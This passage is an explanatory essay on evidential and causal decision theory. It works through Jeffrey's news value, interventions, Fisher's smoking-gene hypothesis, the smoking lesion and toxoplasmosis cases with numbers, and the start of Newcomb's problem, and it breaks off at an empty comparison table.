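# Evidential decision theory and the difference between a sign and a cause

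## What does evidential decision theory tell an agent to do?

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent takes the act that would be the best news, meaning the act that would leave her expecting the most good if she learned she was about to take it. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965; second edition 1983). Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), was developed in the 1970s and early 1980s. Under CDT, a rational agent takes the act with the best expected effects, ignoring anything the act merely indicates. The two theories recommend the same act in most everyday decisions, but they can differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Two examples are the smoking lesion, an imagined condition that causes both smoking and cancer, and Newcomb's problem, where someone has filled a box according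 to a forecast of the agent's choice.

### Credence, utility and conditional probability

Both theories describe an agent who has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1, and utilities, which are numbers that measure how much she wants each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probability they use as the weight.

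Jeffrey used conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), equals P(A & B) divided by P(A), if P(A) is not zero. This is the credence an agent should have in B if she learns A and nothing else. Philosophers call this way of revising credences conditioning.

Suppose a teacher thinks it as likely as not that a certain student will study for an exam. He gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. His credences in the four combinations are then:

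| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Does not study | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Later he hears that she passed. How confident should he now be that she studied? Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

Learning that she passed raises his credence that she studied from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.82, although no exam result can cause the studying that came before it. Most of the trouble over EDT arises because conditional probability measures evidence, and an event can be evidence about what came before it as well as what comes after.

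### The student who need not study

The student has the same credences as her teacher. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, supplies her utilities, which reflect that she wants to pass and also wants to enjoy herself:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would rather have had the fun (5 against 1 if she passes, −2 against −8 if she fails). She concludes that she should not study.

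In decision theory, one act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world. Dominance is often an excellent reason to choose an act, but here it gives the wrong answer, and so does the most obvious calculation. If the student weights passing and failing by their unconditional probabilities, studying scores 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−8) = −3.05 and not studying scores 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.85. Changing the 0.55 would not help, because not studying has the higher value whether the student passes or fails.

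The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses the same student and explains that her reasoning ignores how studying raises the probability of passing. She has used the same probability of passing for both rows of the table.

One fix is to keep unconditional weights but describe the states so that the act doesn't affect which one holds. Let the states be "I would pass whatever I did", "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would fail whatever I did", with credences 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which fit the figures above. Not studying no longer dominates, because in the second state studying brings a pass worth 1 and not studying brings a failure worth −2. Studying now scores 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

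Jeffrey's repair leaves the student's table as it stands and lets the weights vary with the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A & S), summing over the states S

The V of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the V of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. EDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest V, so under EDT she should study.

Jeffrey called himself a Bayesian because he accepted this kind of rule. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* he distinguished two policies that are both called Bayes's rule. The first is to update one's beliefs by conditioning, and the second is to choose whatever maximises expected utility. He accepted the second and said that by the first standard he was not a Bayesian at all.

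### News value

Jeffrey defined V for any proposition to which the agent gives some probability, not just for acts. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) says that an agent prefers X to Y when, all things considered, she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is true. V expresses that ranking in numbers, which is why philosophers call it news value.

While the student is undecided, with an even chance of studying, her prospects average out at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.25. Learning that she will study would raise this figure to 0.1, so it is good news, while learning that she won't would lower it to −0.6. The same formula applies to news that is not about her acts. If she learned only that she will pass, she would infer, as her teacher did, that she had probably studied, and her prospects would be worth 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 5, or about 1.7. If she had thought herself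 less likely to study, learning that she will pass would be even better news, because she would be more likely to have had fun as well. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that, on Jeffrey's account, the desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways it could be true, so it shifts when the agent's beliefs about those ways shift, even if her basic wants stay the same.

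### Why the division into states does not matter

A partition is a set of states that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Pass and fail make one partition, but the student could instead divide the possibilities by whether the exam is easy or hard. Suppose the two are equally likely. If she studies, she is certain to pass an easy exam and has an 80% chance of passing a hard one. If she doesn't study, her chances are 40% and zero. These average to the same 0.9 and 0.2 as before. Studying is worth 1 if the exam is easy and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.8 if it is hard, which averages to 0.1. Not studying is worth 0.8 if the exam is easy and −2 if it is hard, which averages to −0.6. Both averages equal the values she got using pass and fail.

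This result holds whatever the numbers are. A possible world is a complete way things might turn out. The news value of X is the average value of the worlds in which X is true, each weighted by its probability given X. Splitting X by a partition means sorting those worlds into bins, averaging within each bin, and then averaging the bins by their weights. Sorting first doesn't change the overall average. Schwarz's chapter illustrates this geometrically, treating a proposition as a region of logical space and its desirability as the weighted average over any parts it is divided into.

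With unconditional weights, the advice can depend on how the states are divided. If the states are an easy paper and a hard paper, the two acts score 0.1 and −0.6. If the states are passing and failing, the same acts score −3.05 and 1.85, so the student gets opposite advice from two accurate descriptions of her position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more extreme case found by the philosopher David Lewis, in which each state is a set of worlds that are equally good for the agent, such as "things turn out worth 5" or "things turn out worth −2". The value of any act together with such a state is the value named in the state, so every act gets the same score. A rule with unconditional weights therefore needs a further principle to determine which partitions are allowed.

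Joyce thinks that any theory of choice real people could use must be independent of partition. He compares Jeffrey's theory with that of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose formula weights states by their unconditional probabilities. That formula is sure to give correct answers only for what Savage called "grand world" decisions, in which the state and the act together settle everything the agent cares about. Nobody draws up a table that detailed before deciding whether to revise. Jeffrey's formula works with a coarser table because V(A & S) can itself be an average over whatever the table leaves open.

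The agent can even leave out states and list only the outcomes of each act. A puzzle in Schwarz's textbook shows why this is convenient. Someone offers you either £10 for certain or a gamble on a coin flip that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. They will flip the coin only if you choose the gamble, so "the coin lands heads" is an awkward state to use. But the outcomes are clear: the gamble gives an even chance of £20 or nothing, and the other option gives £10. If you value money in proportion to its amount, the two are equally good.

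### A rule that needs no concept of cause

Jeffrey's formula does not refer to causation. The student's belief that studying helps enters the calculation only as the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, and someone with no views about causation could follow the rule. Some philosophers consider this a considerable advantage, because probabilistic independence has a one-line definition (A is independent of B when P(A | B) = P(A)), whereas philosophers have long disagreed about how to analyse causation and still do. Schwarz's chapter quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought the word "cause" so misleading that he wanted its "complete extrusion from the philosophical vocabulary". Positivists had a similar motive, since they distrusted any concept they could not define through observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey left causation out because he thought a theory should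 not include a concept it can do without. By Joyce's account, Jeffrey still recognised that decision theory has to take an agent's causal beliefs into account, and he made several serious attempts to analyse them in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, holds that no such analysis can succeed.

EDT also ties choice closely to desire. If V measures how desirable an act is, all things considered, then an agent who follows EDT takes the most desirable act available to her. A causal decision theorist must say that a rational agent will sometimes take an act that is less desirable, in this sense, than another she could have taken. Schwarz grants that this sounds odd at first. The causal theorist answers that news value is the wrong measure, because an agent deliberates to produce a good outcome rather than to get evidence of one.

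The theory also has a mathematical foundation in a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved in 1966. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then some pair of functions, one for probability and one for desirability, reproduces those preferences through Jeffrey's formula. Joyce calls the result the "gold standard" among theorems of its type. In general, though, more than one pair will fit. In the student's case, a credence of 0.66 in passing, with suitably adjusted utilities, ranks every combination of studying and passing exactly as her actual credence of 0.55 does. An observer who knew all her preferences could not tell which credence she held. This does not trouble Joyce. He argues that theories that do extract a single set of credences from preferences rely on implausible assumptions, such as Savage's assumption that there are imaginary acts that lead to equally good results in all circumstances.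 He would rather place constraints directly on belief.

*Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published in 1981) calls the noncausal theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical", but not quite right. Lewis objects that in some cases it recommends "managing the news" about matters the agent cannot control. Stating that objection exactly requires a way to write down the difference between a sign and a cause.

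### Common causes and interventions

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference between a sign and a cause. A coin lands heads either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and you find the two equally likely, so your credence that the second toss will land heads is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, your credence that the coin favours heads rises to 0.8 by Bayes' theorem. Your credence in heads on the second toss then rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, even though the first toss has no influence on the second.

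A causal graph represents such facts with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. For the coin, an arrow runs from the bias to each toss, and no arrow joins the tosses. The bias is their common cause, which statisticians also call a confounder, and it accounts for all of the correlation between them. If you found out that the bias was 80%, your credence in heads on the second toss would be 0.8 whatever the first toss had shown. Philosophers say that the bias screens off the first toss from the second. C screens off A from B when P(B | A & C) = P(B | C).

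Now suppose that instead of making the first toss, someone places the coin on the table heads up. The coin shows heads, but you learn nothing about its bias, so your credence in heads on the next toss should stay at 0.5. This is an intervention, which means that something from outside sets the variable and cuts its links to its usual causes. On the graph, one deletes every arrow pointing into the variable and leaves the rest. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop this way of reasoning about causes, writes do(A = a) for an intervention that gives A the value a. So P(second heads | first heads) is 0.68, and P(second heads | do(first heads)) is 0.5.

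Ordinary language has a similar contrast between two ways of supposing. Schwarz's example is the hypothesis that Nazi Germany succeeded in building nuclear weapons in 1944. If Germany did succeed, something must have prevented the weapons' use, perhaps sabotage, since we know that Hitler used none. If Germany had succeeded, Hitler would probably have used them. The indicative version works like conditioning, in that we add the supposition to what we already believe and explain the result as best we can. In the subjunctive version, we keep the past as it was as far as possible, change the one event and work out what would follow.

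Now suppose that studying has no effect on the student's exam result, and that the two have a common cause, an aptitude that half of all students have. Students with the aptitude always pass, and those without it pass one time in ten. Those with it also enjoy the subject, so eight in nine of them study, compared with one in nine of the others. The student does not know which group she is in. The credences in the table at the start of this section are still correct, since half of the students study, 90% of those who study pass, and 20% of those who do not study pass. Jeffrey's formula uses only those credences and her utilities, so it still gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Yet her chance of passing would be 0.55 whether a tutor forced her to study or locked up her books to stop her.

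### The causal rule in two forms

Causal decision theory exists in several versions. Lewis's version begins with what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what she now does. She may be unsure which of them is true, but her present act cannot change which it is. She should therefore weight them by her unconditional credence:

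U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K), summing over the dependency hypotheses K

Brian Skyrms had arrived at nearly the same rule a year earlier, in 1980. Each of his Ks fully specifies the factors outside the agent's influence. Within each K, he averages over the things she can influence, weighted by conditional probabilities. He then averages the results, weighted by her credence in each K.

In the aptitude case, the student gives credence 0.5 to the hypothesis that she will pass whatever she does, and 0.5 to the hypothesis that she has one chance in ten whatever she does. Under the second, studying is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −7.1. So U(study) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−7.1) = −3.05. The same calculation for not studying gives 1.85. These are the figures the student reached earlier by her bad argument. That argument was bad because studying affected the result. Here studying has no effect, so the causal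 decision theorist endorses the argument. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore accuse each other of versions of the student's fallacy. An evidential decision theorist will say that the student is still making her old mistake, since she ignores the difference her act makes to the probability of passing.

In a shorter form of the rule, which uses Pearl's notation, the agent chooses the act a for which E[V | do(a)] is greatest, where E stands for expected value. She compares acts by working out what to expect if an intervention set her act to a. Her choice may have causes, but the rule evaluates the act as though it had none, so that it carries no information about its origins.

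The connection between the forms is easy to see when some factor C, such as aptitude, takes in every common cause of act and result:

P(S | A) = Σ P(C | A) · P(S | A & C)

P(S | do(A)) = Σ P(C) · P(S | A & C)

An agent who conditions on her act revises her credence about C, whereas intervention leaves that credence unchanged, just as Lewis and Skyrms leave the weights on their hypotheses unchanged. Causal decision theorists who work with interventions say explicitly that every variable stays fixed except the choice and whatever it influences.

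The earliest causal theories, from Robert Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, used conditionals, which seem simpler than dependency hypotheses. They weighted each outcome by the probability of "if I were to do A, this outcome would result". Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes a problem with this rule. Someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you accepted. Then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, so both get probability zero. The bet's expected utility is therefore zero, no worse than refusing, even though accepting guarantees a loss. Lewis avoided the problem by having his dependency hypotheses specify the chances of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves. Gallow argues that the founders of causal decision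 theory disagreed about how much such conditionals settle, but that all of them, even Skyrms, who distrusted the conditionals of ordinary English, could accept a formulation in terms of these conditionals. Their rules agree when the facts are determinate enough.

Joyce goes further and includes EDT in the same framework. On his analysis, both evidential and causal decision theory hold that an agent should choose the act that is most desirable on the supposition that she performs it. An evidential theorist makes the supposition by conditioning, and a causal theorist makes it subjunctively. He concludes that "all value is news value" from some point of view, and that the two sides disagree only about which point of view suits a person who is choosing.

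### When the two theories agree

Because Jeffrey's formula holds for every partition, it holds for the partition into dependency hypotheses:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A & K)

This formula differs from Lewis's U(A) only in how it weights each hypothesis K. EDT uses P(K | A), and CDT uses P(K). If P(K | A) = P(K) for every act and every hypothesis, V and U are equal for every act, so the theories must give the same advice. This condition means that the act gives the agent no evidence about how the world was already arranged, and that every correlation between act and outcome runs through the act's effects. On a causal graph, it holds when the agent is certain about every common cause of the act and the outcome.

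The original student meets the condition. Her studying correlates with passing only because studying helps, and learning that she will study leaves her credences unchanged at 0.2 for "pass whatever I do", 0.7 for "pass only if I study" and 0.1 for "fail whatever I do". The student who is unsure whether she has the aptitude does not meet the condition, because learning that she will study raises her credence that she has it from one half to eight ninths.

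| | V(study) | V(not study) | U(study) | U(not study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying causes passing | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Aptitude causes both | 0.1 | −0.6 | −3.05 | 1.85 |

Lewis allowed that causal relations very often suit the noncausal theory, though he insisted that even then "the full story is causal". The two theories can also agree on what to do when the causal relations don't suit it, provided that the act is a weak enough sign of the outcome. Suppose that aptitude still accounts for the whole correlation between studying and passing, but the correlation is weaker, so that 80% of those who study pass and 30% of those who don't study pass. V(study) falls to −0.8 and V(not study) rises to 0.1. The evidential student then decides not to study, as the causal theory recommends, although studying would still be evidence that she will pass.

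## When is an act a sign of an outcome it does not cause?

An act is a sign of an outcome it doesn't cause when some other factor influences both and the agent doesn't know whether that factor is present. People who see a therapist tend to be more anxious than average, but cancelling the appointment would not make them calmer. Cases like this are the standard counterexamples to EDT. The best known is the smoking lesion, in which a bodily defect makes people want to smoke and gives them lung cancer. Philosophers invented the case, and smoking does cause lung cancer, but the example comes from a hypothesis that an eminent scientist seriously proposed.

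### Fisher's hypothesis

In the 1950s, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher disputed the growing evidence against cigarettes. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely to be heavy smokers than other hospital patients were. When the *British Medical Journal* called for a publicity campaign, Fisher (1957) replied in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* that researchers had not yet excluded other explanations. The early stages of cancer might lead people to smoke, or perhaps neither caused the other and both were "influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype".

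A correspondent, Robert McCurdy, pointed out that genes could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common over time. Fisher agreed, but he saw no reason to assume that the rise had the same cause as the difference in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers.

Fisher then looked for evidence in twins. Identical twins share a genotype, so if genes influence smoking, their habits should be more alike than those of fraternal twins. In German data on men, Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, found distinct differences in smoking habits in 12 of 51 identical pairs and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. A writer in the *New Scientist*, under the name "Geminus", objected that identical twins might simply copy each other. Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*, answered with further data, mostly on women. Of 27 identical pairs who grew up apart, 4 differed in smoking habits,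 compared with 5 of 26 pairs raised together.

These figures are decent evidence that genes influence smoking. Fisher's explanation also required the same genes to influence lung cancer, and for that he had only analogies, such as the different cancer rates in different strains of mice. StatsChat (2013), a blog about statistics in the news, describes later research that went against him. Animal experiments showed that smoking could cause cancer, and studies of twins and measured genotypes showed that genetic differences contribute too little to explain the correlation. The blog post *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports that the historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was naive, unlike the cigarette executives, who had plenty of evidence that their product was deadly.

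Geminus also pointed out that, under the hypothesis, people who are going to die of lung cancer will do so whether or not they smoke. He thought there was no support for this and hoped that heavy smokers would not take comfort from it. If the hypothesis were true, smokers would still get cancer far more often than non-smokers, and decision theorists ask whether that would give anyone a reason not to smoke.

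### From the gene to the lesion

In the 1969 paper that introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, Robert Nozick described a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of them had a fatal hereditary disease and a hereditary tendency to choose an academic life, and the other had neither. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional athlete. Choosing the academic life would give him evidence that he has inherited the disease, but it can't change who his father was.

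Nozick noticed a difficulty with his own example, since preferring the academic life seems to be as good a sign of the tendency as choosing it. Defenders of EDT later developed a similar thought into the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who knows her own motives learns nothing more from her act. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that, according to critics, such attempts to reconcile EDT with causal decision theory fail.

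*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) uses such cases to argue for a causal theory. It starts from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask of each act "what would happen if he performed that act". In one case, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He has learned that kings without charisma often do such things and often lose their thrones to revolts, while charismatic kings seldom do either. Revolts happen because a king lacks charisma, not because of whom he sends for. Solomon doesn't know whether he is charismatic, and he cares more about his throne than about the woman.

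Under EDT, Solomon should leave her alone, because sending for her would be a sign that a revolt is coming. He may have excellent moral reasons to leave her alone, but doing so wouldn't make him any more likely to keep the throne. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gibbard and Harper used V for an act's news value and U for its causal expected utility.

Brian Skyrms discussed the smoking case in 1980, and Lewis set out the general pattern in 1981. A 1983 dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory*, already listed "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's. Philosophers now usually discuss a version with a lesion instead of a gene.

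### The smoking lesion in numbers

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an arterial lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get lung cancer. Smoking has no effect on cancer, and an agent deciding whether to smoke can't find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth 1,000 to her, whether or not she gets cancer, and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000.

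To work out what she should believe, we also need to know how common the lesion is and how strongly it affects smoking. Suppose that 20% of people have it, that 90% of them smoke, and that 10% of everyone else smokes. A typical group of 1,000 people then looks like this:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Total | Get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 180 | 80 | 260 | 179 |
| Don't smoke | 20 | 720 | 740 | 27 |
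| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 206 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. For example, 99% of the 180 smokers with the lesion and 1% of the 80 smokers without it get cancer, for a total of 178.2 + 0.8 = 179.

Suppose the agent regards herself as a typical member of this population, and start with the evidential calculation. If she conditions on smoking, she considers only the 260 smokers. Of these, 180 have the lesion, so her credence that she has it rises from 0.2 to 180/260, or about 0.692. Her credence that she will get cancer becomes 179/260, or about 0.6885. If she conditions on refraining, she considers only the 740 non-smokers. Her credence that she has the lesion falls to 20/740, or about 0.027, and her credence that she will get cancer is 27/740, or about 0.0365. The news values are:

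V(smoke) = 1,000 + (1 − 0.6885) × 1,000,000 ≈ 312,500

V(refrain) = (1 − 0.0365) × 1,000,000 ≈ 963,500

Under EDT she should refrain, and by a huge margin.

For the causal calculation, she supposes an intervention on smoking, which leaves her credence that she has the lesion at 0.2. Her chance of cancer is the same whichever act she considers:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | do(refrain)) = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206

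The causal expected utilities therefore differ only by the pleasure of smoking:

U(smoke) = 1,000 + (1 − 0.206) × 1,000,000 = 795,000

U(refrain) = (1 − 0.206) × 1,000,000 = 794,000

Under CDT she should smoke.

To see exactly where the two calculations part, it helps to work out what each act is worth with the lesion and without it:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 11,000 | 991,000 |
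| Refrain | 10,000 | 990,000 |

With the lesion, for example, she has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, which is worth 10,000, and smoking adds 1,000. Both theories use the same four values and, as in the aptitude case, differ only in the weights. Under CDT, she gives the lesion column a weight of 0.2 whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, she gives it 0.692 if she smokes and 0.027 if she doesn't. Smoking then scores badly because most of its weight falls on the lesion column, where both acts score badly. Smokers do better than non-smokers both among people with the lesion and among people without it, but worse in the population as a whole, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

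The numbers don't need to be this extreme. Lewis considers anyone who can take a small good worth g, when taking it would be a sign of an evil that costs e. Under EDT, she should decline the good whenever

P(evil | take) − P(evil | decline) > g/e

For the smoker, g/e is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, and the difference between the two probabilities is about 0.652. If 5% of smokers and 4.8% of non-smokers got cancer, the difference would be only 0.002, but she should still refrain under EDT. So someone who thinks a lesion with such strong effects is too far-fetched to teach us anything can assume a much weaker correlation, and the theories will still disagree. They agree if she values smoking at more than about 652,000, because she should then smoke under EDT as well.

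### A kitten in place of a cigarette

The smoking lesion is an awkward example because readers have to keep reminding themselves that smoking is harmless in it. The *toxoplasmosis dilemma*, described in an Alignment Forum entry, has the same structure with a more believable cause. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a parasite that passes between cats and rats. Infected rats are less averse to the smell of cats, so cats are more likely to eat them and pick up the parasite. People can catch it too, and for a while after 2011 some researchers thought it might make people fonder of cats. According to the entry, those studies may not have replicated, but the dilemma assumes that they did.

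In a hypothetical experiment, each subject may pet a kitten. Of those who pet it, 20% have a latent infection, compared with 10% of those who don't. You are now offered the same choice. Your kitten is known to be safe, so petting it can't infect you. Petting it adds 1,000 to your utility, and having the infection subtracts 10,000,000.

If you condition on petting the kitten, your expected value is 1,000 − 0.2 × 10,000,000 = −1,999,000. If you condition on leaving it alone, your expected value is −1,000,000, so you should leave it alone under EDT. But you already have the parasite or you don't, and petting the kitten can't change that. If half of the subjects in the experiment petted the kitten, then 15% of them were infected, and if you treat your choice as an intervention, your own chance of infection is 15% whatever you do. Petting is then worth −1,499,000 and refraining −1,500,000, so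 you should pet the kitten under CDT.

In real life, people who love cats presumably spend more time with them and so have more chances to catch the parasite. Loving cats would then be a cause of infection as well as a sign of it, which is why the kitten in the example has to be safe.

### Why refraining looks like a mistake

The simplest argument for smoking is that refraining has no effect on the lesion. If the government in this imaginary world banned cigarettes and everyone obeyed, 206 people in a typical group of 1,000 would still get cancer, and 260 would lose the pleasure of smoking. Someone who gives up smoking because of the statistics likewise loses that pleasure and does nothing to prevent cancer.

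An evidential decision theorist can agree that the smoking ban is pointless. If nobody is allowed to smoke, not smoking is no evidence that a person lacks the lesion, so a legislator who followed EDT would vote against the ban. But she might still choose not to smoke while it was legal, because then her choice would be evidence. Causal decision theorists find it hard to see why this difference should matter to her, since abstaining does no more for her health when smoking is legal than when it is banned.

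Another argument for smoking is that it is better both if she has the lesion (11,000 against 10,000) and if she doesn't (991,000 against 990,000). This is the dominance reasoning that failed for the student, whose studying affected her result. Smoking doesn't affect the lesion, so a causal decision theorist accepts the reasoning here. An evidential decision theorist accepts it only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and the lesion is not independent of smoking. The argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts EDT, because the two sides disagree about which kind of independence it needs.

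A third argument is harder for evidential decision theorists to answer. Suppose a friend of the agent has seen a scan that shows whether the agent has the lesion. The friend wants what is best for her but isn't allowed to tell her the result. Whatever the scan shows, the friend will hope that the agent smokes, since she will probably get cancer anyway if she has the lesion and will probably be fine if she doesn't, so she may as well enjoy herself. Even a friend who follows EDT will hope this, because once the friend knows whether the agent has the lesion, her smoking is no further evidence about whether she will get cancer.

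An evidential decision theorist can reply that the agent has to act on her own evidence, not her friend's. That is often a good reply. If I don't know whether a surgeon who had seen my scan would advise an operation, I can't follow her advice. But here the agent knows what her friend would advise, because the advice is the same whatever the scan shows. She also knows that if she saw the scan herself, she would want to smoke after either result.

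The *toxoplasmosis dilemma* adds an argument about planning ahead. Suppose you learn about the experiment before you have seen the kitten or felt any urge to pet it, and you can commit now to petting it or not. Even if you follow EDT, you should commit to petting the kitten if the average subject would enjoy it. Your petting would no longer be a sign of infection, because it would result from your earlier commitment. But if you don't commit, under EDT you should refrain when the kitten arrives. You would then give up a pleasure you would earlier have committed to, even though nothing about your health had changed.

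Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the average results of agents who follow each theory, and conclude that those who follow CDT do better. With the figures above, if 20% of each kind have the lesion, those who follow CDT all smoke and average 795,000, while those who follow EDT all refrain and average 794,000. In the population as a whole, smokers average about 312,500 and non-smokers about 963,500, which the evidential side can cite in its favor. But that gap exists because people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, not because smoking harms anyone. The comparison between followers of the two theories avoids this problem by assuming that the lesion is equally common among both. That assumption is open to the objection that statistics about other kinds of chooser may not apply to such agents.

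### Managing the news

Lewis sums up the case against EDT by saying that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". He understands why the theory is attractive. The agent would like to learn that she is going to perform the act with the highest news value, and she can make sure of learning it by performing that act. But he thinks that seeking good news can get in the way of seeking good results. The person who gives up the small good to avoid bad news is like an ostrich with its head in the sand, because the evil is just as likely to come as before.

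Someone might reasonably give up the small pleasure of smoking to avoid months of worry about bad news. If that worry matters to them, it belongs in the utilities as an effect of smoking, and a causal decision theorist could also recommend refraining. Lewis excludes this reply by assuming that neither the distress of bad news nor the satisfaction of facing it bravely counts significantly, so the agent gains only news by refraining. He considers a theory refuted if it recommends giving up the small pleasure for news alone.

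The agent can be open to this charge without deceiving herself. If the population figures apply to her and she refrains, her chance of cancer is only about 3.6%, and she is right to be relieved. Her belief is accurate, as is that of the smoker who becomes 69% confident that she will get cancer. Lewis objects to her giving up 1,000 for the relief. If she has the lesion, she gains nothing in return, and if she doesn't have it, she was never in much danger.

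Joyce makes a somewhat different complaint, about how the evidential theorist supposes that she will act. He can't object to her caring about news as such, since he holds that all value is news value from some point of view. On his account, she goes wrong by asking what she would expect if she learned that she had refrained, as a doctor reading her file might. Because she is still making the choice, she should ask what would happen if she refrained, and she would have exactly the same arteries. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce considers refraining so clearly irrational that he uses the case as a premise in arguing about Newcomb's problem, where intuitions are much more divided.

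In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), Gallow argues that causal decision theorists should distinguish between two kinds of news an act can provide. He agrees that it is irrational to favour an act merely because it indicates that the world is good in ways one can't control. But an act can also indicate that it is in a position to make the world better, and he thinks this does count in its favour. Suppose my knee aches before it rains, and I tend to pick up my umbrella when it aches. Finding myself picking up the umbrella is bad news about the weather, but it is also evidence that the umbrella will be useful.

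Refraining from smoking gives the agent no good news of this second kind. Smoking is worth 1,000 more than refraining whether or not she has the lesion, so no matter how confident she becomes that she doesn't have it, she gets no evidence that refraining will do her good.

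## Why does the same reasoning look right in Newcomb's problem?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT leaves $1,000 behind because leaving it is a sign that she is about to get $1,000,000. Many people who think it foolish to give up smoking because of the lesion find this choice sensible, even though the two cases have the same probability structure. The evidential choice looks better in Newcomb's problem because the sign is so reliable and the people who act on it end up richer.

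### A thousand dollars and perhaps a million

You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined you and forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, but you know her forecasts are usually right.

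The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, and Nozick's 1969 article about it started a craze among philosophers. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they disagreed about what it was. Philosophers still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, as reported in the encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes, 31.2% favoured taking one, and the rest chose neither answer.

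Let R be the predictor's accuracy, and assume that it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. If utility is proportional to money, the news values are:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Someone who takes both boxes is sure to get the $1,000 but gets the million only if the predictor was wrong. If the predictor is right with probability R, taking one box has the higher news value when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. In Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor is right 95% of the time, so taking one box is worth $950,000 and taking both is worth $51,000.

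The threshold is barely above one half because the visible prize is so small compared with the hidden one. If the visible prize is K and the hidden one is M, then R must exceed 1/2 + K/(2M). With $900,000 in the transparent box, the predictor would have to be right more than 95% of the time. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts how Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993. In his 1993 book he observed that people's inclinations also depend on the amounts, since few people mind leaving $1 behind but few are willing to leave $900,000.

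The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on R at all:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both is worth $1,000 more in either column. Nozick discussed readers' letters about the puzzle in Scientific American (1974) and noted that many readers rejected this argument because the columns are not probabilistically independent of the acts. As with the lesion, a causal decision theorist replies that causal independence is enough, and that a friend who could see into the opaque box would want you to take both.

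### The smoking lesion under other names

To turn the smoking lesion into Newcomb's problem, we only need to rename its parts:

| Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
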